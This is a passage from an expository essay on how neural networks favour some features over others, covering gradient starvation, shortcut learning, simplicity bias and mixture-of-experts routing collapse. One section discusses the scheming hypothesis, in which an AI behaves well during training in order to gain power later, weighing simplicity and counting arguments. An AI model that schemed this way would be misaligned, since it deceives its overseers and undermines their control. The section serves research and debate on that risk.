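Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the effect by how strong a feature is rather than how often it occurs. Their opening example has two classes of points, arranged in interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden neurons learned a curved boundary between them, using both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then shifted the crescents slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. Now the network learned to use only horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Neither longer training nor weight decay nor the Adam optimiser restored the curve.

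Their theory applies to very wide networks, whose weights move so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of them. For each training example and each weight, one can record how much a small increase in the weight would raise the example's margin. This gives a matrix with one row per example and one column per weight. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, factors it as

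$$Y\Phi_0 = U S V^\top$$

where $\Phi_0$ contains the effects on the outputs and $Y$ attaches the sign of the right answer. Each row of $V^\top$ is a feature, which here means a direction in which the weights can move. The matching number $s_j$ on the diagonal of $S$ is the feature's strength, and the matching column of $U$ gives its weight in each example. If $\theta$ is how far the weights have moved and $\hat y$ the network's outputs, the network's response to the features is

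$$z = U^\top Y \hat y = S V^\top \theta$$

Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the network's final response to $j$, that is, if $dz_j^*/d(s_i^2) < 0$. The asterisk marks the value at the end of training with weight decay.

Pezeshki and colleagues' main theorem concerns two features that overlap slightly:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2} & -\varepsilon \\ \varepsilon & \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s_1^2 > s_2^2 \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{dz_2^*}{ds_1^2} < 0$$

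If $\varepsilon$ were zero, each feature would belong to its own example and neither would affect the other. With some overlap, strengthening the stronger feature reduces what the network learns about the weaker one. The theorem assumes a nearly linear network, two classes and two weakly coupled features. The researchers argue that the same reasoning extends to more features, and they tested the theorem's predictions on ordinary networks.

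The effect can be modest. In one of their small demonstrations, the first feature helps with both of two examples, and the second helps with one and hurts the other. With a weight decay coefficient of 1, raising the first feature's strength from 2 to 6 increases the response to it from 1.46 to 3.62 at the minimum of the loss. The response to the second falls by about a quarter, from 0.21 to 0.16.

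The theorem is also narrower than its name suggests, because it shows that strong features hold back weak ones, but not that early features permanently hold back late ones. A feature's strength in this sense is fixed before training by the data and the initial network. It measures how much response the network gets for a given movement of its weights, much like the efficiency that decides between circuits in Varma and colleagues' account of grokking. Because the network is nearly linear and has weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, which training reaches from any start. A network that had learned the weak feature first would eventually reach the same minimum.

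### Penalising confident answers

Pezeshki and colleagues also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. With penalty strength $\lambda$, the loss becomes

$$L = \sum_i \left[\log(1 + e^{-m_i}) + \frac{\lambda}{2} m_i^2\right]$$

Each example's margin now has a best value, at which the penalty balances the push towards more confidence, so $1/(1+e^{m}) = \lambda m$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, this happens at a margin of about 3.4. A larger margin increases the loss, so the network can't keep lowering its loss by relying more and more on a feature it has already learned.

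The best margin is also the same for every example. A strong feature usually contributes more to some examples than to others, so a network that used only this feature would overshoot that margin on some and fall short on others. To even out the margins, it has to use weaker features too. In the demonstration with two examples, the responses would settle at a ratio of 1.4 to 0.2 however strong either feature was. But if two features contribute to every training example in the same proportion, the penalty does not push the network to learn the second, because doing so would not make the margins more even.

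One test used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network must separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only shape can't get more than 75% accuracy. On the test images, ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%.

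To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the digits and left only the colours. Both networks were right 9.4% of the time, so both had learned to use colour. But the network trained with spectral decoupling was much less confident, and when the digits were present, their shape could outweigh the colour.

Colored MNIST is not a clean case of one feature blocking another, though, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. A network should therefore give colour more weight even if shape gets all the gradient it can use. More importantly, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method they compared on the test environment, where the colours are reversed. Developers who didn't know about a shortcut would have no such test, and the researchers say the results should be read only as a probe. They also noticed that the best moment to switch on the penalty was when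 ordinary overfitting began, which suggests developers might be able to find that moment without reversed examples.

The other main test was to classify hair as blond or dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. Only 0.85% of the training photos show blond men. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.35% with ordinary training to 83.24% with spectral decoupling, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. But this experiment used a variant of spectral decoupling that pulls outputs towards a chosen value instead of zero and has separate settings for blond and dark hair, four in total. Separate settings can also make a network more likely to answer "blond", which would raise accuracy on blond men even if the network had learned nothing new about hair.

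These tests infer starvation from accuracy. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measured the gradients directly, in networks that combine different kinds of data about items linked in a graph. In one version, the images, the weaker source of information, got a strong gradient at first, but it shrank as the dominant source reduced the error that both shared. Adding a separate training objective kept the image part learning, as expected if the shared error had been the obstacle.

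### Features that networks learn but barely use

A classifier's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features extracted by the earlier layers. When a network fails to use a useful feature, the earlier layers may have failed to extract it, or the last layer may have given it too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) distinguishes these cases by keeping the earlier layers of a trained network fixed and training a new last layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.

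Their main example was Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. When the background matched the bird in every training image, the network's accuracy on its worst group of test images was 38.4%. But the same network reached 94% on birds against a plain grey background, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on such images. In the standard version of the dataset, where the background matches 95% of the time, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, a new last layer raised it from 46.9% to 88.3%.

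Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a picture's logits were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. This matches the simple model in which circuits add their contributions to a shared output. The bird circuit worked well, but the background circuit usually outweighed it when the two raised the logits of different classes.

But these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, so they could learn about birds before the background in Waterbirds began reducing the error. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) gave such a network a new last layer without training its earlier layers on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% when they trained the whole network on Waterbirds first. So most of the useful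 features were there before the background could block them. On the paper's other datasets, training on the task improved the features more.

Izmailov and colleagues also compared ordinary training with group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with ordinary training. After the researchers replaced the last layer of both networks, accuracy was 90% with group DRO and 91.1% with ordinary training. Group DRO had therefore mostly changed how much weight the network gave to its features, rather than which features it had.

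Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with stacked images are better evidence about starvation because they used no pretraining. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify. When both halves predicted the answer perfectly in the training images, the networks relied on the top digit alone and got 0% accuracy on the worst group, where the two halves disagreed. A new last layer still raised accuracy to a high level when the bottom half showed other digits or items of clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. When the top digit was wrong in 1% of the training images, a new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy even for cars and trucks.

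However, a new last layer can sometimes use information that the earlier layers preserved but did not learn to extract. Kirichenko and colleagues ran an extra comparison to check for this and concluded that the networks had learned a non-trivial representation of the harder half.

So a network's answers can make starvation look more complete than it is. In these experiments, gradient descent failed to build the neglected feature only when another feature predicted every training answer and was far simpler. Otherwise the neglected feature was present but had little influence on the answers, and adjusting one layer was enough to increase its influence.

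### How exceptions keep a rival growing

A 1% rate of exceptions can make such a difference because the exceptions continue to produce error. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated how much signal is left for a feature that always predicts the answer once the network has learned a shortcut that is right on a fraction $r$ of the examples. A network that makes the best use of the shortcut alone gives its answer a probability of $r$. On the examples where the shortcut is right, the wrong answer still gets a probability of $1-r$, and on the others it gets $r$. The average is $2r(1-r)$. Before training it is 0.5, so the reliable feature's gradient shrinks by a factor of

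$$4r(1-r)$$

This is 0.36 for a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, 0.04 at 99%, and zero at 100%. A perfect shortcut can stop the model from learning the reliable feature at all, while an imperfect one only slows that learning.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on a harder variant of the parity task. In one version, the right answer was the product of ten inputs, each +1 or −1, and the product of four other inputs agreed with it 90% of the time. The network learned the four-input shortcut first. Almost all the neurons that computed the shortcut kept computing it, while other neurons gradually learned the real rule. With an unlimited supply of new examples, networks eventually learned the real rule perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. With a limited supply, slower learning led to worse final accuracy, so delaying a feature can have the same practical effect as blocking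 it.

The shortcut also remained after the network had learned the real rule. It was still helping to lower the loss on the data the network was seeing, so this isn't a case of the shortcut surviving a change in the data. If the shortcut is again right 90% of the time, its best strength is $\log 9$, about 2.2, when the network has learned nothing else. That best strength falls as the reliable feature becomes stronger. Qiu and colleagues write that it goes to zero in the limit, but their loss formula gives a limit of half the original value, about 1.1. On balanced data the best strength is zero, and the researchers found that retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights attached to the shortcut's neurons.

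Last-layer retraining doesn't always remove a shortcut, though. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but is still susceptible to spurious correlations.

Evidence from natural images also suggests that shortcuts can keep networks from making good use of better features. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as classifying tissue samples and fabrics, where fine texture matters more than shape. The networks based most of their decisions on coarse patterns such as shading, although the fine detail was more informative. New networks trained and tested on images with the coarsest patterns removed relied more on fine detail and were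 up to 10% more accurate.

This comes close to the test for a blocked rival because it disables the incumbent. The gain in accuracy shows that the original networks had not made full use of the fine detail, but not whether they had failed to learn it or had learned it and given it too little weight. Şirin and colleagues' method of removing patterns from the images can't distinguish between these possibilities.

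In transformers, attention can also shrink a circuit's gradient while the network's error is still large. An attention head divides its attention between the words or symbols in its input, and the gradient on each one's score is proportional to the share of attention it already gets. If a useful symbol's score is 5 lower than another's, it gets less than 0.7% of the attention, so its gradient is weak. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, trained a small transformer on simple programs and found that the gradients for variable names stayed low early in training, then surged.

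Zhao and Du call this gradient starvation and interpret the surge as evidence that punctuation and other syntax had been suppressing the circuit for variables. A circuit whose parts must all develop together would also learn slowly and then speed up, even without a competitor. But they found that the head's attention was fixed on syntax early on and that accuracy rose quickly when its attention moved to the variables, which fits their explanation. Under either explanation, the variable circuit was delayed but did eventually develop.

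How quickly the signal fades also depends on the optimiser. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, evens out the size of an update across the directions in which a weight matrix can change. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) shows, in a simplified model of how transformers learn facts, that this weakens the slowdown from confident answers. Under ordinary gradient descent, the time needed to learn a fact grows as a power of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the target error rate. Idealised Muon removes this power-law dependence, so reaching a very low error rate takes much less extra time.

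## Simplicity, availability and frequency as head starts

Multiplying weights can widen a small lead, and gradient starvation can hold back the feature that is behind, but neither explains which feature leads at first. A calculation with a single weight explains much of this.

Suppose a feature appears in a fraction $q$ of the training examples. Where it appears, its size is $a$, and its sign matches the right answer a fraction $r$ of the time. One weight connects it to the output. At the start of training, when the network gives both answers a probability of 0.5, the feature's contribution to the output grows at a rate of

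$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,(2r-1)\,a^2$$

A feature that appears twice as often is learned twice as fast at first. The initial speed also grows with the square of the feature's size, because a larger input gives the weight a larger gradient and makes each change in the weight affect the output more. A feature that is right 60% of the time but is three times as large starts more than twice as fast as one that is right 90% of the time. Size is one source of availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from its input.

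The formula assumes that one weight is enough to use the feature, which isn't true of complex features. Suppose middle values of a number indicate one class, while high and low values both indicate the other. Raising the weight on that number helps with the high values and hurts equally with the low ones, so the weight's average gradient is zero. The network can use the feature only by combining several neurons.

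### Complete reliance on the simplest feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests how strong simplicity bias can be, using datasets in which every feature predicts the answer perfectly but some are simpler than others. In one dataset, each example consists of 50 numbers. The first is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separates the classes. The other 49 are slab features. Each has a range of five regions that alternate between the classes, so separating the classes takes four cuts. The researchers then rotated the data so that no single input corresponded to one feature.

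After training, the researchers shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, which removes its connection to the answer, and measured how well the networks' outputs still separated the classes. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the score to about 0.50. Shuffling all 49 slab features left it at 1.00 and hardly changed the networks' logits, so the networks had ignored these features even though each one predicted the class perfectly.

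Changing the type of network, the optimiser or the scale of the starting weights made no difference in these tests, nor did using weight decay or increasing the number of complex features from 49 to 249. But networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple feature learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. This is good evidence that the simple feature had kept networks from learning the slabs, although it comes from training new networks rather than disabling the simple feature in a trained one.

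The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above a photo of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photo of a truck, and trained four standard image classifiers. Shuffling the digits reduced the score to between 0.50 and 0.53, while shuffling the photos left it at 1.00, although one of the classifiers could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photos alone. The digits' greater availability may have contributed along with their simplicity, since a white digit on a black background has more contrast than most photos and varies less from one image to the next.

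In these experiments, the simple feature always predicted the correct label, and training stopped when the loss fell below 0.01. By then the probability of the wrong answer averaged about 1%, so the slab features got about a fiftieth of the signal they had at the start. Kirichenko and colleagues' results on similar images suggest that a few examples where the simple feature fails can be enough to keep the harder feature growing.

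In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, however, exceptions to the simple feature did not lead networks to learn the more complex ones. The experiment made the simple feature uninformative in a tenth of the examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, and included seven-region slab features that predicted the label perfectly. A tenth of the original error signal should have remained for learning the slabs. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and got about 95% of new examples right, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings.

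Their accuracy on the training examples was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had memorised most of the exceptions. This removed the error that could have trained the slab features. Qiu and colleagues' networks couldn't memorise because they got an unlimited supply of new examples, and they eventually learned the reliable rule. But memorisation doesn't explain everything, because with stronger weight decay, Shah and colleagues' networks stayed at 95% on both training and test examples even after 10 million updates. There was still error to learn from, but perhaps weight decay shrank the beginnings of slab circuits faster than the gradient could enlarge them.

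Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that more data should favour complex features. They treat learning as compression, which minimises the combined length of a rule and the corrections it needs. A complex rule is longer, but with enough examples it shortens the corrections by more than the length it adds. On their partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks switched from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

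Shah and colleagues' networks do not seem to fit this account. The simple feature is uninformative in about 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples, and correcting those takes about 4,000 bits. A slab rule needs 56 numbers, 50 for a direction and six for cuts, which is under 600 bits at 10 bits each. An ideal compressor would have used the slab rule, but gradient descent did not, so how easily it can find a rule must matter as well as how short the rule is.

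### Giving the complex feature the lead

Shah and colleagues also tried giving the complex features a head start. They trained a network on slab features alone until it was right every time, then replaced one of the slabs it wasn't using with a simple feature and continued training. The network began to use the simple feature too, possibly because some loss remained, but didn't rely on it exclusively. When they started instead from weights halfway between this network's and random ones, the simple feature took over completely, which suggests that a head start must be large to preserve a complex feature.

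When all the features were equally simple, networks with different random starting weights relied on different slabs. This resembles the circles in modular addition, where the starting signal affects which frequencies survive.

In 2020, Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen trained networks on images with two features that predicted the label equally well. The networks typically favoured the feature that was easier to read out of the untrained network with a simple weighted sum.

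### When a less predictive feature wins

Real shortcuts are often less reliable than the features they displace. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varied predictivity and availability separately. Each example contained two hidden numbers: a core feature whose sign matched the right answer 90% of the time, and a shortcut whose sign matched it at most 90% of the time. The researchers multiplied each number by a chosen amplification, spread the result over 100 inputs and added the two together. They then compared a trained network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier.

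When two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they could prefer the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. A shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature produced a clear bias, which increased with the network's depth. The best classifier would weight the core feature about two and a half times as heavily as this shortcut, so a network can be biased towards the shortcut and still rely mainly on the core feature.

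Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for when the shortcut has more influence. If $a$ is a feature's amplification and $\mu$ its average size within a class, a network with one layer of ReLU neurons is more sensitive to the shortcut when

$$a_s\,\mu_s > a_c\,\mu_c$$

where $s$ stands for the shortcut and $c$ for the core feature. On their scale, $\mu$ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time, 1.04 at 85% and 0.25 at 60%. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time would then need to be 1.24 times as large as the core feature, and one that is right 60% of the time about 5 times as large. These numbers are only a rough guide. The derivation assumes a very wide network and classes whose examples hardly vary, in which case both features would be right almost every time.

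The researchers proved that amplification causes no such bias in linear networks, and linear networks were relatively unbiased in their experiments. A larger feature gets a faster start in a linear network too. But neither feature is perfect here, so some error remains after the network has learned the larger one, and training can gradually correct the balance by reducing that error. A nonlinear network can reduce the error in other ways, including memorising exceptions, which may be why its bias lasts.

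Size also affects which features a network relies on in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the answer. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds against the wrong background. These changes made the background less available without changing how predictive it was in the training data, so availability was part of the reason the network relied on it too much.

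In ordinary data, a shortcut's availability is hard to separate from its correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of shortcuts in trained networks and found that it rose with this correlation. In the same experiments, the imbalance in the Waterbirds training set, where most of the birds are land birds, also acted as a shortcut, even though it isn't a visible feature.

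### Frequent features

A feature's frequency affects how much of a network's internal activity it takes up, not only how confident the network becomes about it, which was the subject of the earlier result on rare features from Tachet des Combes and colleagues. *Representation biases* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which features that a network learned first took up more of its activity than equally useful ones it learned later. Making a feature more common changed the order of learning and similarly affected how much activity the feature took up.

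The gap narrowed when the researchers trained on the harder feature first, but the order did not fully explain it. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent, while the natural ways of representing a linear one are interchangeable. These experiments measure how strongly a network represents a feature, not how much the feature influences its answers.

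### Learning one unit at a time

Shah and colleagues' networks stop at the simplest feature, but in many other experiments networks learn simple solutions first and then more complex ones. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) offer a general explanation of this order in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions, like the top of a mountain pass. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training passes close to a series of saddles and slows down near each one.

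The saddles exist because a large network can behave like a smaller one. If nine of a network's ten neurons have zero weights, the network computes only what a single neuron could. Once the active neuron's weights reach their best values, its gradient is zero, and so are the gradients of the nine inactive neurons. Real training only comes close to such a point, so the inactive neurons' weights are tiny rather than zero. The loss stays on a plateau until the weights of one of these neurons, which grow faster as they get larger, are large enough to reduce the loss noticeably. Training then approaches the best solution for two neurons.

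Zhang and colleagues call a solution simple if it needs few active units, which may be neurons, the pattern detectors of a convolutional network or attention heads. What becomes active next depends on the architecture and, in a two-layer linear network, on the data. Early in training, the weights for a pattern of strength $s$ grow in proportion to $e^{st}$, where $t$ is training time. If all the weights start at about 0.001, those for a pattern half as strong as the strongest will have reached only about 0.03 when the strongest pattern's weights reach about 1.

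In a simplified attention layer, the order of learning depends on the starting weights. Each head's output multiplies three sets of its own weights, so the heads follow the same growth law as the cubed circuits, and the head that happens to start ahead grows much faster than the others. Zhang and colleagues call this a "rich-get-richer process". When they made all the patterns in the data equally strong, the later plateaus disappeared in the linear network but not in the attention layer, where differences between the heads' starting weights still separated the stages. Adding more heads shortened the plateaus because the largest starting values were then closer together.

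The other heads can still become useful later, even if the leading head's advantage grows early in training. Once the leading head has reduced the error as far as one head can, the remaining error trains the next head.

This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' main result. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, training moves on from the simple solution only if that solution leaves some error. In Shah and colleagues' data, the simple feature left almost no error, so their networks stopped at the simple solution.

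The version with exceptions is harder to reconcile with the theory. The simple feature left some error there, and the networks did become more complex, but they did so by memorising the exceptions. The theory orders solutions by the number of active units, which does not determine whether a new unit learns a general rule. It also leaves out weight decay, which may have prevented further growth in the networks that stayed at 95%.

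Even when a later feature does develop, it can take a very long time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, relate the delay to the "leap", which is roughly the number of new inputs a network has to combine before any of them becomes useful. They conjecture that with $d$ inputs, training time grows roughly as

$$d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$$

and proved a version of this for certain functions. With 50 inputs, a leap of 4 would take about 2,500 times as long as a leap of 2, so a delay can amount to blocking.

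It's not clear how far this applies to large models. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the stages covers two-layer networks trained with very small steps, and the clearest stages require small starting weights. They also found that networks of tanh neurons probably don't follow the pattern in general. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the link between these stages and the specialisation of attention heads as not yet fully established for transformers of realistic size.

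### What would make a goal simple?

Researchers have demonstrated extreme simplicity bias mainly on partly artificial data because there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature, as *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out. The simplicity of goals is even harder to define. It matters for the debate about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training in order to gain power later.

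Joe Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (2023) distinguishes two measures of simplicity. The first is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten as a computer program, which depends on the programming language. The second is the number of weights the network uses to carry out the algorithm. Carlsmith often prefers the second because weights are a resource that training has to allocate. An algorithm that needs fewer weights leaves more for other tasks, so it could get more reward.

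One argument for expecting schemers is that training may favour simple goals. Many different goals could motivate scheming, and the simplest of them is likely to be simpler than the goal developers intend, such as being helpful and honest, which may be complicated. The counting argument, which *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes, is instead that schemers are likely because more possible goals lead to scheming.

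Carlsmith's main objection is that simplicity depends on what the network already represents. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand its situation, whatever its goal. To pursue one of them, it needs only the extra weights that connect the concept to its behaviour. He illustrates this with a model that has a trillion weights and about $10^{15}$ concepts. Fifty bits can pick out any one of them, so at one weight per bit, a simpler goal would need at most about 50 fewer weights, or one twenty-billionth of the total. Scheming might also need extra weights for reasoning about when to behave well and when to stop doing so.

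He accepts that some concepts may be easier than others to turn into goals, and that schemers would have more concepts to choose from. But he thinks the resulting advantage is probably very small.

However, a rule that saves only a few weights can have a large head start. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the simple rule also needed only a few weights fewer than a slab rule, and the networks had plenty of capacity for both. The networks relied on the simple rule because gradient descent could learn it much faster. To know whether simple goals have an advantage, researchers would have to compare how quickly training connects different concepts to behaviour.

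If a model already represents two concepts, changing a few weights may be enough to turn either into a goal. The formula for a single weight would then roughly apply to both, with reward in place of right answers. The head start would go to the concept that is more often active in training, more strongly represented and more closely connected with rewarded actions. A concept that the model still had to build would start far behind, no matter how short its description was.

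This makes a different prediction from simplicity alone. Carlsmith imagines an AI trained to collect gold coins, where the simplest long-term goal is maximising hydrogen. If training always selected the simplest goal, the AI might pursue hydrogen even though hydrogen played no part in its training. He doubts this, and the formula supports his doubt, because a concept that is never active has a $q$ of zero and gets no gradient. But the concepts that are active in training include the intended goal and the reward itself, so this head start would not favour schemers in particular.

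## Expert routing, where the parts used most are trained most

In the examples so far, the training data mostly determined how often each circuit was active. Some networks have a component that selects which parts process each input, and training changes its selections. In these networks, a part that learns faster can also start receiving more of the training data.

### How a router chooses experts

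A mixture-of-experts layer consists of many separate subnetworks, called experts, and a small router. For each input $x$, usually one word or piece of a word, the router gives every expert a score. It turns the scores into positive weights $p_i$ that add up to 1, and the layer computes

$$\text{output} = \sum_i p_i\, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. Most routers keep only the few highest-scoring experts and set the other weights to zero. This lets a network have many more weights without needing much more computation per word. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, trained language models of this kind, including one in which 4 of 256 experts processed each word. Many of today's large language models use the same design.

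### Two experts and one input

Take two experts whose outputs are single numbers, both 0 at the start. The router gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the right output is 1. If $e$ is the remaining error and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the router's scores, the equations in Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, become

$$\frac{dE_i}{dt} = p_i\,e, \qquad \frac{d(q_1 - q_2)}{dt} = 2\,p_1 p_2\,(E_1 - E_2)\,e$$

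With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the first expert's output to 0.06 and the second's to 0.04. Both experts have the same error, but the first learns 50% faster because its router weight is 50% larger. Its output is now closer to the target than the second's, so gradient descent starts to raise its router score. The higher score increases its weight, which speeds up its learning further.

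If the router and the experts learn at the same rate, training ends with router weights of about 0.64 and 0.36, and the first expert supplies 74% of the output. With the router frozen at 0.6 and 0.4, it would supply 69%. Feedback through the router therefore widens the lead only a little, because the error that drives learning vanishes before the lead can grow further. The second expert also learns throughout training and ends with an output of 0.73.

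Now suppose the router uses only the expert with the highest score. The first expert learns the right answer, and the second gets no gradient. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) points out that the router weights that produce the second expert's score don't get any gradient from this input either. When the same input comes up again, the router makes the same choice.

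Unlike a circuit held back by gradient starvation, an unused expert gets no gradient however wrong the network's answers are. This also protects what the expert has already learned, because inputs routed to other experts can't overwrite it.

Random noise in the scores can make the router sometimes pick the second expert. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to scores 0.41 apart. If the router adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, it picks the second expert about 39% of the time. Once the scores are 5 apart, it does so only about once in 5,000 times. Shazeer and colleagues used noise of this kind, though training also adjusted the size of the noise in their networks.

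### From one input to many

A real router sees many different inputs, and Ahrac and colleagues show why an expert's advantage on one carries over to others. Each expert has its own router weights $r_i$, and its score on an input $x$ is $r_i \cdot x$. When the expert processes $x$, gradient descent changes both $r_i$ and the expert's first layer of weights by multiples of $x$. If the expert helped, its score on another input $x'$ rises in proportion to the overlap $x \cdot x'$, so the router tends to send it similar inputs.

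Because the experts used most are trained most, different experts can come to handle different groups of inputs if those groups hardly overlap. But if all the inputs have a lot in common, one expert's early advantage can spread to most of them.

Ahrac and colleagues tested whether routers and experts develop together in this way. In three language models, experts responded more strongly to inputs on which the router gave them higher scores. In one of these models, OLMoE, this correlation was already present after 5,000 training steps. But the correlation doesn't show that the experts used most early in training increase their lead, because it would also appear if the experts divided the work evenly.

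### What happens without balancing

Shazeer and colleagues observed that routers tend to end up giving large weights to the same few experts. They called the imbalance self-reinforcing, since favoured experts learn faster and the router then selects them even more. To counteract it, they added up each expert's router weights over a batch of examples and called the total its importance. They then added a penalty to the loss:

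$$L_{\text{importance}} = w \cdot \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of importance}}{\text{average importance}}\right)^2$$

A second penalty did the same for the number of examples each expert received.

They tested the penalties on the network with 256 experts. Without the penalties, the most-used expert received 17.8 times the average number of examples, and the network's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, was 39.8. With one or both penalties, the most-used expert received between 1.07 and 1.47 times the average, and perplexity was 35.6 or 35.7.

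Each word goes to 4 of 256 experts, so a load of 17.8 times the average means the busiest expert processed about 28% of all words. The load was about as uneven as if 25 experts had shared all the work equally and the rest had done nothing. Shazeer and colleagues had set the router's starting weights to zero to give all experts about the same load at first, so almost all of the imbalance developed during training.

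The experiment shows that balancing prevents concentration and improves predictions. It is weaker evidence for the feedback loop, because the researchers did not give chosen experts a head start and check whether those experts ended up being used most. Some experts might have received more words because their random starting weights were more useful.

Later networks show the same problem. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) describes a network with 16 mixture-of-experts layers of 64 experts each. Without balancing, every layer had under-trained experts, and they made up more than half of the experts in the first and deepest layers. *OLMoE* (2024), the report on the open model of that name, found that a balancing penalty improved predictions after only a few billion words or word pieces of training.

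Concentration isn't always harmful, though. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a change that raised the average number of experts effectively in use from 1.88 to 3.25 did not improve accuracy at recognising emotions. The few experts in use may already have been enough for that task.

### Whether a neglected expert can come back

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, modelled the feedback directly. Every time the router picks one of two experts, that expert's score rises, while all scores decay. If $d$ is the difference between the scores, then

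$$\frac{dd}{dt} = a \tanh\frac{d}{2T} - \gamma d + h$$

where $a$ is the strength of the reinforcement, $\gamma$ the rate of decay, $T$ the randomness of the choice and $h$ any outside advantage of the first expert. When $h$ is zero and $a$ is below $2\gamma T$, every lead dies away. Above that threshold, even a tiny lead grows until one expert dominates.

With $\gamma = T = 1$ and $a = 3$, for example, the leading expert ends up with about 93% of the inputs. The other expert would need an outside advantage of more than 0.42 to displace it. A smaller advantage would have decided the winner at the start but can't reverse the result later. In Kiselev's model, the incumbent therefore has a lasting hold in the strong form. But the model rewards an expert for being picked, whether or not that expert reduced the error, so it assumes the rich-get-richer effect rather than deriving it from gradient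 descent.

Xu and colleagues derived the router's behaviour from the gradient and got a milder result. In a model where every expert contributes at least a little to the output and can learn freely, no expert's weight ever goes to zero. Recovery can still be slow. For two experts, if the neglected one has weight $p$ and a constant advantage $\Delta$,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\Delta$$

The weight appears squared because a small $p$ weakens the gradient on the expert's score and also reduces the effect of any change in the score. With $\Delta = 1$, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 54 units of time, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 506.

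They also tested recovery in a small language model with eight experts per layer, two of which processed each input. They pushed an expert's average weight down to between 0.5% and 4%, then continued training without any balancing. Recovery to 5% took an average of 796 steps, counting experts that had not recovered by step 1,024 as taking 1,024. When the researchers removed part of the gradient that distinguished the expert from its main rival, recovery took 44 steps longer. So the router's gradient can help bring back a neglected expert. However, these experts had been in regular use before the researchers suppressed them, and the gradient would favor an expert less if it had never learned anything useful.

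### How developers keep experts in use

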